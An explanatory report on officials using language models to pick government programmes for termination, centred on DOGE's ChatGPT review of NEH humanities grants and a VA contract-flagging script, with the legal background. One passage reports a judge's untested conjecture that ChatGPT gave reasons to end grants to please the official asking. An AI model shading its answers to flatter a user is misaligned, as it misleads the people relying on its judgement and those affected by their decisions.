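# Use of large language models to review and cut government programmes without officials understanding them

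## How governments end programmes, and what a language model changes

Since 2025, officials in several governments have used large language models to help choose which public programmes to end. These programs, of which ChatGPT is the best known, learn patterns from a vast body of text and generate answers word by word from the text a user supplies. In the case with the most public evidence, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort in the US executive branch, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of humanities grants. The government then cancelled more than 1,400 grants (Ascher, 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*). A federal court ruled the cancellations unlawful in May 2026, and the case is under appeal.

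Other officials have used similar tools on contracts and regulations. An agency under orders to cut has good reason to want speed, but speed also lets an official end a programme without reading about it, and sometimes without deciding which criterion it failed. How much that matters depends on what the law requires of someone who ends a programme. Most of the documented cases fall under US law.

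### Grants, contracts and regulations

A grant is money that an agency awards for a purpose Congress has chosen to support, such as medical research or a museum exhibition. A contract buys something the government needs, such as software or building maintenance. A regulation is a rule with legal force that an agency issues under a statute, and it can bind people who have never dealt with the agency.

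Congress creates a grant programme by statute and an agency runs it. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, ranks statute first among the authorities over an award, followed by federal regulations, then agency guidance and the terms of the grant agreement. An official who wants to terminate a grant early needs a ground consistent with all of them. The government-wide rules contain four, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration's Grant Terminations* (2026). Both sides may agree to stop, the recipient may withdraw, or the agency may terminate the grant because the recipient broke the terms or because the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The last ground dates from 2020, was amended in 2024, and applies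 only "to the extent authorized by law". An agency that relies on it must at least tell the recipient why. Since January 2025, agencies have more often cited a mismatch with the administration's policies than a breach by the recipient.

The scope of the priorities clause is disputed. Twenty states, three governors and the District of Columbia challenged the administration's reading of it, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney. On 17 July 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts ruled for the states and against using the clause to end grants after award, National Law Review reported. By then, the White House Office of Management and Budget had proposed letting an agency end an award whenever the agency finds that doing so is in its own interest. Congress has barred the office from finalising that rule through 11 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform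 Guidance* (2026).

Contracts are easier to end because a contracting officer, the official with written authority to bind the government, can stop one for the government's convenience even if the supplier has done nothing wrong. The supplier may then claim costs and dispute the amount, according to a guide to the grant rules by the vendor Granted AI (2026).

Repealing a regulation is slower, because an agency must generally follow the procedure it would use to make one. It publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and invites public comments. It then responds to the significant ones and publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. By statute, an agency may skip the comment stage if it has good cause to find it "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest".

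### The duty to give reasons

That statute is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which also gives people harmed by an agency's final action a general way to challenge it in court. A judge must set aside action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". The Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025) traces the modern meaning of this phrase to a Supreme Court case, *State Farm* (1983). An agency must examine the relevant data and rationally connect the facts it found to its choice. It fails if it relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. It also fails if its explanation is too implausible to attribute to expertise or a difference of view.

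*State Farm* was itself about a repeal. The government had withdrawn a rule requiring automatic seatbelts or airbags in new cars, and the Court found the withdrawal arbitrary. As the law professor Pierce (2026) summarises it, the agency had failed to consider an alternative to repeal and had relied on a factual finding that conflicted with the evidence.

In this narrow form of review, judges may not replace the agency's judgement with their own or uphold a decision for a reason the agency did not give. They compare the agency's reasons with the administrative record, meaning the documents the agency had before it when it decided. The text of the Act in the U.S. Code (2011) calls for review of "the whole record". So if an official ends a grant and the only reason on file is a sentence that ChatGPT wrote, the agency will have to defend that sentence.

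A new government can still change course. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* the Supreme Court held that a change of policy faces no stricter test than any other agency decision. The agency must explain the change, but it need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one. Courts do not review some choices at all, such as how an agency divides a lump sum that Congress has given it without further instructions.

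A recipient may not get the money back even if the government explained its decision badly. Claims for more than $10,000 under a government contract belong in a specialist court, the Court of Federal Claims, which has no general power to issue injunctions. In two preliminary orders in 2025, on education and health research grants, the Supreme Court indicated that demands to restore grant payments probably belong there too. In the health case, Justice Barrett's deciding opinion left challenges to the underlying policy guidance with the ordinary district courts. A recipient may therefore have to bring two lawsuits, one after the other. The Congressional Research Service notes that lower courts have struggled to apply these short orders, and that recipients have won some grant cases and lost others.

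### DOGE and the orders of early 2025

President Trump created DOGE on 20 January 2025 by executive order, a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Executive Order 14158, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (Federal Register, 2025), renamed an existing technology office the US DOGE Service and set up a temporary organisation inside it, due to close on 4 July 2026. It also required every agency head to form a DOGE team of at least four people. The order listed the typical members as a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and an attorney, with no specialist in the agency's own field.

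Formally, the team leads advised and the agency kept the power to end a grant or contract, but practice was often different. Associates of Elon Musk, the businessman who led the effort, made consequential decisions and overruled career staff and even Trump's own officials, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026). This affects the duty to give reasons, because the official who signs a decision and must later explain it may not be the person who made it.

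Three further orders set the tasks:

- Executive Order 14151, also of 20 January, gave agency heads sixty days to end "equity-related" grants and contracts "to the maximum extent allowed by law", along with offices and programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The text in the Federal Register, *Ending Radical and Wasteful Government DEI Programs and Preferencing* (2025), contains no definition of DEI or of "equity-related".
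- Executive Order 14219, of 19 February, required agencies to review all their regulations, with some exemptions such as military and immigration matters, and to list within sixty days those that fell into any of seven classes. The classes in the Federal Register's *Ensuring Lawful Governance and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Deregulatory Initiative* (2025) include rules that rest on anything other than the best reading of a statute, and rules whose costs to private parties outweigh their public benefits.
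- Executive Order 14222, of 26 February, gave agency heads thirty days to review all existing grants and contracts within its scope, in consultation with their DOGE team leads, and to end or renegotiate them "where appropriate and consistent with applicable law". The Federal Register's *Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency" Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025) puts money for educational institutions and foreign entities at the head of the queue, and exempts direct assistance to individuals, the military and law enforcement, among others.

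The deadlines fell on 21 March, 20 April and 28 March 2025 respectively. DOGE had a larger role in the work on regulations than the order alone suggests. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's DOGE to Lead White House Purge of Federal Regulations* (2025) reported, citing a White House fact sheet, that DOGE and the budget office would draw up the list of rules to rescind. None of the orders mentions artificial intelligence. But they required judgements on an enormous number of documents within weeks, under tests that were in places very loose, so it is understandable that a small team of technologists turned to a language model.

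DOGE's temporary organisation reached its end date in July 2026. *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026) reports that DOGE claimed savings of $215 billion, but that the White House budget director told Congress he had no plans for a closing report. The Philadelphia Inquirer counted nearly two dozen people hired or vetted by DOGE who were still in government that month. In a case about access to Social Security data, a federal judge held that DOGE could not escape responsibility for its conduct simply by expiring.

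### What a model does with a yes-or-no question

Suppose an official wants to know whether a grant to a county library relates to DEI. The official writes a prompt containing the question and the material it applies to, perhaps a two-sentence summary of the grant. The software splits this text into short fragments, and the model uses patterns learned in training to compute how likely each possible next fragment is. If "Yes" is much more likely than "No", the program will usually print "Yes". It then adds "Yes" to the text and repeats the calculation, one fragment at a time, until it has produced a sentence or two of explanation.

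The answer depends on the text in the prompt, so a model given only a summary can't use the full application unless the product lets it search for more. If the summary mentions a wheelchair ramp, the word "accessible" may lead the model to classify the grant as DEI, since the government sometimes uses the label "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". If the official does not define DEI, the model relies on what the term tends to appear beside in ordinary writing. The wording of the question also affects how many grants are flagged, because far more grants "relate to" a subject than have it as their main purpose. An official who picks one phrase over the other has made a policy choice, perhaps without noticing.

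A bare yes or no also does not show how close the call was. Most products add some randomness when they choose among likely words, so a borderline document may get a different answer on a second run. The model generates its short written reason, or rationale, by the same process as the answer. When the rationale comes after the answer, it is a plausible continuation of that answer and may not describe how the model reached it. Newer models often generate a long stretch of working before they answer, which tends to improve the result, but an official still cannot assume that the stated reason is what produced the answer.

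When the model marks an item for ending, that mark is called a flag. A false flag is one that a competent reader applying the written criterion would reject. If nobody wrote the criterion down, there is no way to count false flags.

### Sorting a pile or deciding a case

There is a fair case for using these tools. If an agency has 5,000 live awards and thirty days (about 21 working days) to review them, it would need fifteen people working full time to spend half an hour on each award, or about ninety to spend three hours. An agency that cannot spare them will fall back on a keyword search or a sample, and neither is obviously better than a model. Human reviewers are also inconsistent. Two experienced officers will disagree about borderline files, and one officer may judge the same file differently when tired. With a model, the agency can at least ask the same question in the same words about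 every document, and keep the prompt and the answers for others to check.

Elected governments are also entitled to new priorities, and disliking a particular set of cuts is no argument against the method used to choose them. Ron Sanders, a former associate director of the federal personnel office, told Bogardus and Waldman that it takes an outsider to ask some of the hard questions, and career staff with inside knowledge to answer them. A model could plausibly help ask those questions. Even Ascher, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact and a critic of the administration's use of AI, thinks models may suit much of an agency's work, including surveying research and looking for weak points in a draft rule, provided that accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the output.

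The effect of a model's mistakes depends largely on how officials use its output. They may use it to choose which files to read. If the model flags 400 of 5,000 awards, for example, officers read those 400 files and a sample of the rest, and an officer decides each case and writes the reason. A false flag then wastes some reading time. But if someone copies the flagged rows straight into a list of terminations, a recipient whose award was wrongly flagged loses the grant.

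The two arrangements can look alike from outside, since both end with an official's signature. They differ in whether a person with the knowledge, time, documents and authority to reject the model's answer considered it. One arrangement can also become the other. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, which researchers call automation bias, and a thirty-day deadline discourages careful checking.

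### Three failures of understanding

Officials in these cases have failed to understand different things, and the failures call for different remedies. Some did not understand the programme, including what the grant pays for, who relies on the contract, or what would happen without the regulation. This kind of failure is much older than software. It leads agencies to overlook an important aspect of the problem, in the sense of *State Farm*, and the remedy is to involve people who know the field and give them time to read.

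An official may instead know the programme well but not understand the criterion. Someone who has read the library's entire file still cannot say whether the grant is "equity-related" if no one has settled what that means. A junior clerk given the same instruction would probably ask. A model told to answer yes or no will nearly always do so, and the missing definition goes unnoticed. A more capable model would misread the file less often, but the agency would still have to decide what "equity-related" means.

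Finally, officials may not know what text reached the model, whether a second run would give the same answers, or how far they can rely on the reasons it gives. They can find out much of this by testing the model on files that specialists have already judged. Without such tests, an official may be able to show a court the file and the model's answer, but will struggle to explain how one led to the other.

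## How 1,400 humanities grants were chosen for cancellation

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, archives, museum exhibitions, documentaries and teaching in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. In the first three days of April 2025, officials cancelled nearly all the open grants the agency had made under President Biden. The recipients sued, and emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the lawsuit show how officials chose which grants to cancel.

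Judge McMahon, who decided the case, reconstructed the events from that evidence in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), which represents 81 scholarly organisations, was among those that sued. Its *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) adds details that the opinion leaves out, including the full wording of the prompt, but it is one side's brief.

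### How NEH normally makes and ends grants

Panels of specialists read each application, and NEH staff then make a recommendation. The application next goes to the National Council on the Humanities, which includes 26 private citizens appointed by the president for their knowledge of the humanities or commitment to them. The NEH chair makes the final decision, but by law must normally wait for the Council's advice. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official who has twice served as acting chair, testified that chairs follow that advice more than 90 per cent of the time.

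NEH rarely ended a grant early. Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of cases in his roughly two decades at the agency, and in those the recipient had failed to comply with the grant's terms. He knew of no grant that NEH had cancelled because a new administration disliked the topic.

Congress also directed the agency by statute to support work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of American culture, including the culture of minority, rural and tribal communities. It told the chair to give "particular regard" to scholars and institutions that "have traditionally been underrepresented". An order to stop funding DEI was therefore bound to be awkward to apply at NEH, and anyone applying it needed to know what the statute required.

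### The staff review

Before DOGE arrived, NEH had already begun looking for grants that might conflict with the president's orders. An index of court exhibits published by ACLS (2026) lists an email dated 7 February about the review spreadsheet. Brett Bobley, the agency's chief information officer, had told staff to review every award made since the start of the Biden administration. They rated each one "high", "medium" or "low" for its connection with DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology", and wrote "N/A" where they saw no connection.

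The staff had no definition of DEI from the president's order either. But they knew the programmes, and the scale let them record how strong they thought a connection was. The review itself did not end any grants. Michael McDonald, then the acting chairman, testified that its purpose was to identify grants for potential termination.

### Fox's keyword list

On 12 March McDonald and Wolfson met Nathan Cavanaugh, who led DOGE's "Small Agencies Team", and Justin Fox, a team member who did most of the work at NEH. Both men were in their twenties and had never worked in government, administered grants or judged humanities research. Cavanaugh testified that the team's purpose was to reduce spending at "useless small agencies". McMahon found no indication that either man had read the statute that governs NEH.

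Before the meeting, Fox had already searched the descriptions of NEH grants for words on a list headed "Detection Codes". The list included "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "gay". According to ACLS, it did not include "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual". Fox sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". One of the "craziest" would have worked with Native American descendant communities to show visitors Mesa Verde National Park in virtual reality. Another paid for a book about prison movements concerned with HIV/AIDS. Fox accepted under oath that the labels reflected his and Cavanaugh's subjective views.

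It is less clear how much the list affected the final choice. Fox said he discarded it and did not use it to pick grants for termination. But he emailed the spreadsheet to himself on 3 April under the subject line "Crazy grants", which shows that he kept a copy but does not prove that he used it. McMahon treated its search terms as criteria Fox had applied.

Also on 12 March, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a spreadsheet titled "Biden Grants". It listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million still unspent, which Cavanaugh wrote could "presumably be clawed back". McDonald later testified that he understood the aim was to start with "a clean slate". So from the first day DOGE had two possible reasons for ending a grant: its connection with DEI and the administration that had awarded it. Wolfson sent over the staff's ratings on 13 March.

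### One question, 1,162 descriptions

Fox already had a list of grants with some connection to DEI from the staff ratings. He then turned to the grants that staff had rated "N/A", and testified that his purpose was to find more "to terminate". He submitted 1,162 descriptions to ChatGPT with a standard prompt that included the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

The prompt required ChatGPT to respond factually in less than 120 characters (about twenty words), beginning with "Yes." or "No." followed by a brief explanation. The full version quoted by ACLS also prohibited the phrases "this initiative" and "this description".

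The words "at all" made the question very broad. In his order, the president used the vague phrase "equity-related" for the grants to be ended, but he told agencies to list past recipients funded "to provide or advance" DEI, which is a narrower test. A historian can write a book about racial violence without providing or advancing any diversity programme, even though the book relates to race.

Fox did not define DEI for the model. When lawyers asked him how ChatGPT had interpreted the term, he answered, "I don't know". They also asked whether he had done anything to stop that interpretation from discriminating by race, and he said no. When they asked about sex discrimination, he replied, "It didn't matter. We didn't need to."

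For each grant, ChatGPT received only the short description in NEH's spreadsheet, not the application, the peer reviewers' comments or the staff's assessment. Fox and Cavanaugh had not read those documents either. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at the description, the size of the grant and whether any money remained, and did not consult project websites. He called the description "thorough". Some descriptions give a fair idea of a project's subject, but a reader would need the application to judge the project's purpose or method.

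Fox could have first tested the prompt on grants that NEH staff had already rated, and compared ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings. Nothing in McMahon's account suggests he did.

### What ChatGPT answered

One of the descriptions was for *In the Shadow of the Holocaust*, an annotated English translation of Yiddish and Russian stories by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. It said the work addressed how to bear witness, remember victims and go on living after such destruction. ChatGPT answered "Yes", saying that the anthology "explores Jewish writers' engagement with the Holocaust in the USSR" and highlights memory and resilience. This rationale restates the book's subject without explaining why that subject counts as DEI.

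ChatGPT also answered "Yes" for a documentary about the Colfax massacre of 1873, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. The explanation it generated was that the film explores an event that "significantly impacted Black civil rights". Fox agreed under oath, explaining, "It's focused on a singular race." McDonald testified that he did not think the grant involved DEI. The two men evidently meant different things by DEI, and they had no written definition of it.

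Neither answer is clearly a mistake by the model. If a project can "relate at all" to DEI merely by being about a minority, then a history of Jewish or Black suffering qualifies. The fault is in the wording of the question, which covers both studying a persecuted group and promoting a policy.

Other answers make little sense however the question is read. A whaling museum wanted to build exhibits around a full-size whale skeleton in a new pavilion. Its description promised visitors an "inclusive" and "inquiry-based" experience. ChatGPT answered "Yes" because an inclusive experience was "aligned with DEI principles". The museum was describing how visitors would use an exhibition, and the model's answer seems to have been based on the single word "inclusive".

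The Boston Symphony Orchestra had a grant to digitise deteriorating tapes of Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979. ChatGPT's rationale was that preserving the recordings promotes DEI by "sharing valuable cultural heritage". By that reasoning, almost any archive would promote DEI, including the papers of George Washington, which officials later chose to keep funding.

The project *How the City Became Plastic* studied how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programmes. ChatGPT answered "Yes", summarised the description and added "#DEI" without explaining how the project related to DEI. The reply is nearly 180 characters long and contains the words "This description". Either the model failed to follow its instructions on length and wording, or Fox had used a different prompt for that row. He could have found the overlong replies in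 seconds with a spreadsheet formula.

Two projects about veterans can be compared almost directly. ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese Americans who had served in wars from the Second World War to Afghanistan, because the discussions would recognise the contributions of Chinese American veterans. It answered "No" for a programme of reading about war for veterans and serving military personnel, with separate forums for people in West Texas, because the programme "focuses on veterans". The projects also differed in other ways, but the rationales suggest that ethnicity led to the different answers.

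McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to end grants, and supplied them to please him. The judge's conjecture is possible, but the opinion cites no test of it. It would also have to account for the "No" answers, which probably numbered several hundred. The prompt set a low bar and left a term undefined, which would explain many of the odd results without this conjecture.

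### How the lists were combined

Fox merged the staff's ratings with ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet of 1,057 grants. Each grant had a "Yes" in the column headed "Yes / No DEI?". The "DEI Rationale" column read "NEH identified DEI involvement" for grants that NEH staff had rated. For the rest, Fox copied in ChatGPT's sentence word for word.

The merged list left out some of what the staff had recorded. ACLS says Fox marked staff-flagged grants as DEI, including some that the staff had rated only "medium" or "low". The spreadsheet also did not show that a language model had written many of the rationales. McDonald, who received it, testified that he did not know who had written the rationales or what criteria they had used. He did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT, and did not think AI was appropriate for the job.

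At his deposition McDonald went through some of the rationales and rejected several. One was for a project to digitise flap books (books with parts that the reader lifts) from a medical history library in Minnesota. ChatGPT had written that the project was "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts", which McDonald said "mischaracterizes the grant". He also did not regard a project to digitise African American newspapers from California as DEI. He has good grounds for this in the statute, under which NEH is meant to support work on minority cultures.

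On 31 March Fox pressed McDonald to move faster, writing that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and would prefer that McDonald "remain on our side". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House and its budget office had applied no such pressure, and called the message a "time pressure tactic".

McDonald replied that day and described two lists. One held grants that NEH staff had identified and the agency had been preparing to cancel itself. The other held grants that staff had rated "N/A" and Fox wanted to end. McDonald wrote that he understood DOGE would cancel the grants on both. On Fox's instructions, he had removed from the second list only projects that did not seem to conflict with the administration's priorities.

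The next morning, McDonald tried once more to narrow the cuts. He wrote to Fox that the "N/A" projects were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", and recommended continuing any grant whose "DEI Rationale" itself made clear that the project had no DEI component. To apply this test, Fox and Cavanaugh would have had to read about a thousand very short explanations, perhaps a day's work for two people. But McDonald added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the recommendation.

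### The grants without a DEI mark

They also cancelled roughly 400 Biden-era grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had marked as DEI. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox presumed these grants were "wasteful" unless a review found that they "aligned with the administration". Wolfson testified that he first understood that DOGE was looking for DEI, but that Fox and Cavanaugh later made clear they were also looking for grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

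About 40 Biden-era grants survived. Cavanaugh confirmed that grants related to DEI could not go on the "keep" list. According to ACLS, McDonald and Wolfson could try to save other grants only if they were about the American Revolution or if cancelling them would reflect badly on the administration.

Most of the grants that were kept were for archival projects, such as editions of the papers of George Washington, Thomas Jefferson and Albert Einstein. Another was for adding 200 entries on the Revolutionary era to an encyclopaedia of Virginia. McDonald could not explain why that grant was kept when others that related to inclusiveness were not. Fox's list of grants to cancel also included a Holocaust education programme at Seton Hall University, a Catholic university, which McDonald testified was neither DEI nor wasteful.

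### The letters of 1 to 3 April

Fox drafted the termination notices with a DOGE lawyer and sent them from a Microsoft email account outside NEH's official channels, bypassing the agency's grants office. Each ended with "/s/ Michael McDonald". McDonald had allowed DOGE to use his name, but testified that he had not typed the signature. On 3 April Fox told him that 1,208 of 1,220 notices to organisations had gone out that night. Other notices went to individual scholars.

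The notices used substantially the same text. The version dated 1 April stated that the recipient's grant no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that NEH was redirecting its money "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It claimed that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms, although nobody had made such a finding about individual recipients. It also cited an executive order of 19 February as requiring NEH to drop all activities not mandated by statute. ACLS points out that this order does not mention NEH.

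The letter did not mention DEI or include the rationale from the spreadsheet. The Boston Symphony Orchestra, for instance, could not have learned from it that the objection to its tapes was that they shared cultural heritage. Recipients therefore had no chance to point out obvious misreadings to officials.

Some recipients had planned their work around the money. Katalin Balog, a philosopher at Rutgers University–Newark, had a $60,000 fellowship to write a book about consciousness. She says NEH had required her to take leave from teaching, and she lost the rest of the award partway through the year. Lee Jasperse, who teaches English at the University of Chicago, lost a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society because it depended on $30,000 from NEH.

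McMahon puts the value of the cancelled grants at more than $100 million. In a May 2025 social media post, DOGE claimed savings of $163 million and said future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes".

### Who made the decision

The government argued in court that McDonald had made the final decision and that ChatGPT had only helped Fox understand the grants. In its brief, as quoted by McMahon, the government said Fox had used ChatGPT to "bring out the context" in the descriptions and to "inform DEI rationale". Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step", and McDonald testified that he "was the final decider".

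Some evidence supports this account. Under the president's orders, DOGE was supposed to advise while agency heads decided, and McDonald did help to compile the list of grants to keep. At his deposition, Fox defended several of ChatGPT's answers as his own opinion, including those on the Colfax film and a documentary about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust. He and Cavanaugh also cancelled hundreds of grants that ChatGPT had not marked, so they were not just following its answers.

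But there is very little evidence that officials weighed those answers one by one. Neither Fox nor the government could identify a case in which he had read a DEI rationale, disagreed with it and spared the grant. Fox later agreed with particular answers when lawyers put them to him, but that does not show that he considered them in March 2025.

McDonald's claim that he made the decisions is also weak. He told Fox in an email that the decision was DOGE's, and he could not say how DOGE had chosen which grants to keep or cancel. Bobley wrote to one recipient that "DOGE did indeed cancel your award" and that NEH staff like himself had not realised it was happening. Christopher Thornton, who ran the research division, wrote of a group of cancelled fellowships that "this was not an agency decision". McMahon concluded that Fox and Cavanaugh had made the choices, and ruled the terminations unlawful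 partly on that ground.

Officials did choose to end these grants, as the government said. Fox selected the tool, wrote the question and decided what would happen after a "Yes". But nothing in the evidence indicates that the officials who made the choice had read more than a short description of each project, or that the official with legal authority over NEH's grants could overrule them.

### How many cancellations depended on ChatGPT

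The figures in the court documents do not support the claim, made in some commentary on the case, that ChatGPT's answers were the basis for every termination.

| Group of grants | Number | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions that Fox ran through ChatGPT | 1,162 | ACLS |
| Marked as DEI by NEH staff or ChatGPT | 1,057 | McMahon |
| On DOGE's "to cancel" lists | about 1,477 | McMahon |
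| On those lists without a DEI mark | about 420 | 1,477 minus 1,057 |
| Biden-era grants kept | about 40 | McMahon |

The final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings, according to McMahon's opinion and Cavanaugh's testimony, so 1,057 is not the number of times ChatGPT answered "Yes". Later in the opinion, after several ChatGPT examples, McMahon writes that Fox's process had identified all 1,057 "in this manner", which can give the impression that it is.

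The opinion does not split the 1,057 grants between Fox and ChatGPT, but a rough estimate is possible. The cancelled and kept grants total about 1,517. If staff rated 1,162 of these "N/A", they rated about 355 "low" or higher. If Fox put all 355 on the DEI list, the remaining 700 or so must have come from ChatGPT, which would have answered "No" about 460 times. This assumes that the spreadsheets covered the same grants, which may not be exactly true.

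By that estimate, ChatGPT supplied the recorded reason for just under half of the cancellations. NEH staff had flagged about a quarter of the cancelled grants before DOGE arrived, and a little over a quarter had not been marked as DEI by anyone.

Even for the 700, ChatGPT's answer may not have changed the result often. A "Yes" ruled a grant out of the "keep" list, but only 40 of the 460 grants without a DEI mark survived. Most of those 40 were about the founding of the United States or other subjects that officials favoured. If ChatGPT had answered "No" about the whale skeleton and the Boston Pops, Fox and Cavanaugh would probably have cancelled those grants anyway as "wasteful".

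## Veterans Affairs contracts marked for cancellation by a script

At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), DOGE engineer Sahil Lavingia used a language model to look for contracts to cancel. Unlike Justin Fox, who asked ChatGPT a single question about humanities grants, Lavingia wrote a long prompt with levels, examples and exceptions, and gave the model part of each contract rather than a short description. He also published the code, so outsiders could compare his instructions with the results without waiting for a lawsuit.

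VA provides health care to more than 9 million veterans. It says it has 76,000 contracts, for things as different as nursing home care, boiler maintenance and laboratory equipment. The non-profit newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and the contracts it had flagged, and interviewed Lavingia. It showed the material to half a dozen experts on AI and government procurement, who all said the script was flawed.

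Lavingia had worked for nearly 15 years as a software engineer and entrepreneur, but had no experience of government or health care and no formal training in AI. According to The Public's Radio's *Former DOGE engineer on his experience working for the cost-cutting unit*, he joined DOGE on 17 March 2025. The president's 30-day deadline for reviewing contracts was then eleven days away. Lavingia finished a first version of the tool the day after he joined, using AI to help write the code. He told ProPublica that nobody could review so many contracts in the time allowed "unless you write some code", and added, "But even then it's not really possible."

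### What the model was given to read

The script ran in two passes. In the first, the model extracted the contract number, total value and other details from a contract's text. In the second, it classified the contract as "munchable" (Lavingia's word for one that VA could cancel) or not, and wrote a short rationale.

In both passes the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document. ProPublica puts this at about 2,500 words, but at the usual six characters per English word, including the space, it is closer to 1,700. This covers the first few pages, which contain only sparse summary information.

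OpenAI already sold models that could take in more than 50 times as much text as the one Lavingia used. He said he had to use the older model because VA had already signed a contract for it. ProPublica describes the models he used as outdated, inexpensive and general-purpose, but does not name the version. *Sahil Lavingia's DOGE diary* quotes him complaining that security rules on his government laptop prevented him from installing standard programming tools.

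These constraints explain some of the design, but he did not have to use the opening pages. He could have split each contract into parts, or searched it for the section describing the work and given that section to the model.

### Contracts worth $34 million

In the first pass, the model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each. Some were worth as little as $35,000, so the model overstated their value nearly a thousandfold.

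ProPublica found that some values were wrong because the script had supplied an outdated version of the contract, and others because the model had picked an irrelevant number from the page. Neither error fully explains why the same figure came up so often. The figure might have come from standard wording used in many contracts, but ProPublica does not identify any such wording. Sorting the results by value would have shown the repetition.

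Lavingia did not need a language model to find the contracts' values. USASpending, a public database of federal awards, already listed them accurately, and ordinary software can look up a contract by its number. Waldo Jaquith, a former Obama appointee who oversaw technology contracting at the Treasury Department, said DOGE was looking for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct".

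The general instructions that preceded both passes may have contributed to the errors. They covered munchable contracts, "soft services" and DEI even when the model's only task was to copy out a number. Experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions can confuse a model. Lavingia accepted that his approach had produced wrong values, but said VA staff later corrected them.

### How far a contract was from the bedside

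For the second pass, Lavingia sorted contracts by their distance from patients. Level 0 was direct patient care, such as bedside nurses, which the model was not supposed to mark for cancellation. Level 1 covered necessary consultants whose work VA could not take over, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*. Contracts "multiple layers removed from veterans care" and contracts for DEI were "munchable".

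Unlike Fox, Lavingia gave the model a criterion, but he did not define "necessary consultant" or "core medical/benefits", or explain how VA works or which contracts federal law requires. The larger problem is that a contract's distance from direct patient care is a poor guide to whether a hospital needs it. Nurses need working equipment, patient records and a network connection, and outside companies may supply all of them.

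The model labelled several contracts for internet service at VA offices munchable for this reason. In one rationale, it described internet service as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and added that VA staff could probably provide it. This more or less followed the criterion Lavingia had written. A more capable model might have recognised that a hospital needs the internet, but it would have had to depart from his instructions to spare the contract.

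The model also marked as munchable a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, including at three sites in Maryland. Staff use these lifts to move patients who cannot move themselves, and the contract described them as "critical safety devices for employees and patients". The model entered "not found" in every field, so it had apparently extracted nothing useful, yet the reason it gave was that there was no evidence of "essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". This was too little information to classify the contract, and Lavingia could have added a one-line instruction to send such cases to a person.

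The prompt also told the model to distinguish between two kinds of service without making clear which to keep, according to Shobita Parthasarathy, who directs a science and technology policy programme at the University of Michigan. The model marked many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services". In one rationale, it described the work as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" but still recommended cancelling it. It also marked a core part of VA's system for buying goods and services as munchable.

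The instruction on DEI, by contrast, led the model to flag very few contracts, even though Lavingia left the term undefined, as Fox had. Procurement experts told ProPublica that the first few pages of a contract are unlikely to mention DEI. If VA did have contracts that met this criterion, the script probably missed most of them.

### Could VA staff do the work instead?

Lavingia also asked the model to judge whether VA employees could do a contractor's work and listed tasks he thought the department could "easily" bring in-house. The model flagged more than 500 contracts for this reason, and about a third of its rationales mentioned in-house work.

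A supplier's contract doesn't show whether VA has staff free to take over the work. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies government use of AI, said judging this requires a sophisticated understanding of medical care, hospital management and staff availability. He thought several of the listed tasks were cheaper to contract out, and that doing them in-house could take staff away from patients.

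VA could not easily hire replacements because it had a hiring freeze and the administration was aiming to cut around 80,000 of its nearly 500,000 jobs. Lavingia acknowledged that there was a freeze and that outside companies might do some of these jobs better. He said he did not want to cut contracts that would "cause us to hire a bunch of people in-house", but the prompt contained no warning against doing so.

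He also asked the model to consider whether prices were reasonable, again without giving it any prices for comparison. Jaquith said this is hard even for a person, and that he did not see how a language model could do it without a lot of specialised training.

### Corrections in one direction

Lavingia revised the prompt after seeing results. One section of it contains clarifications numbered 2, 3 and 4, but no 1. He thought they probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague had complained that the script was "not being aggressive enough". He guessed that he had left out the first item because he disagreed with it.

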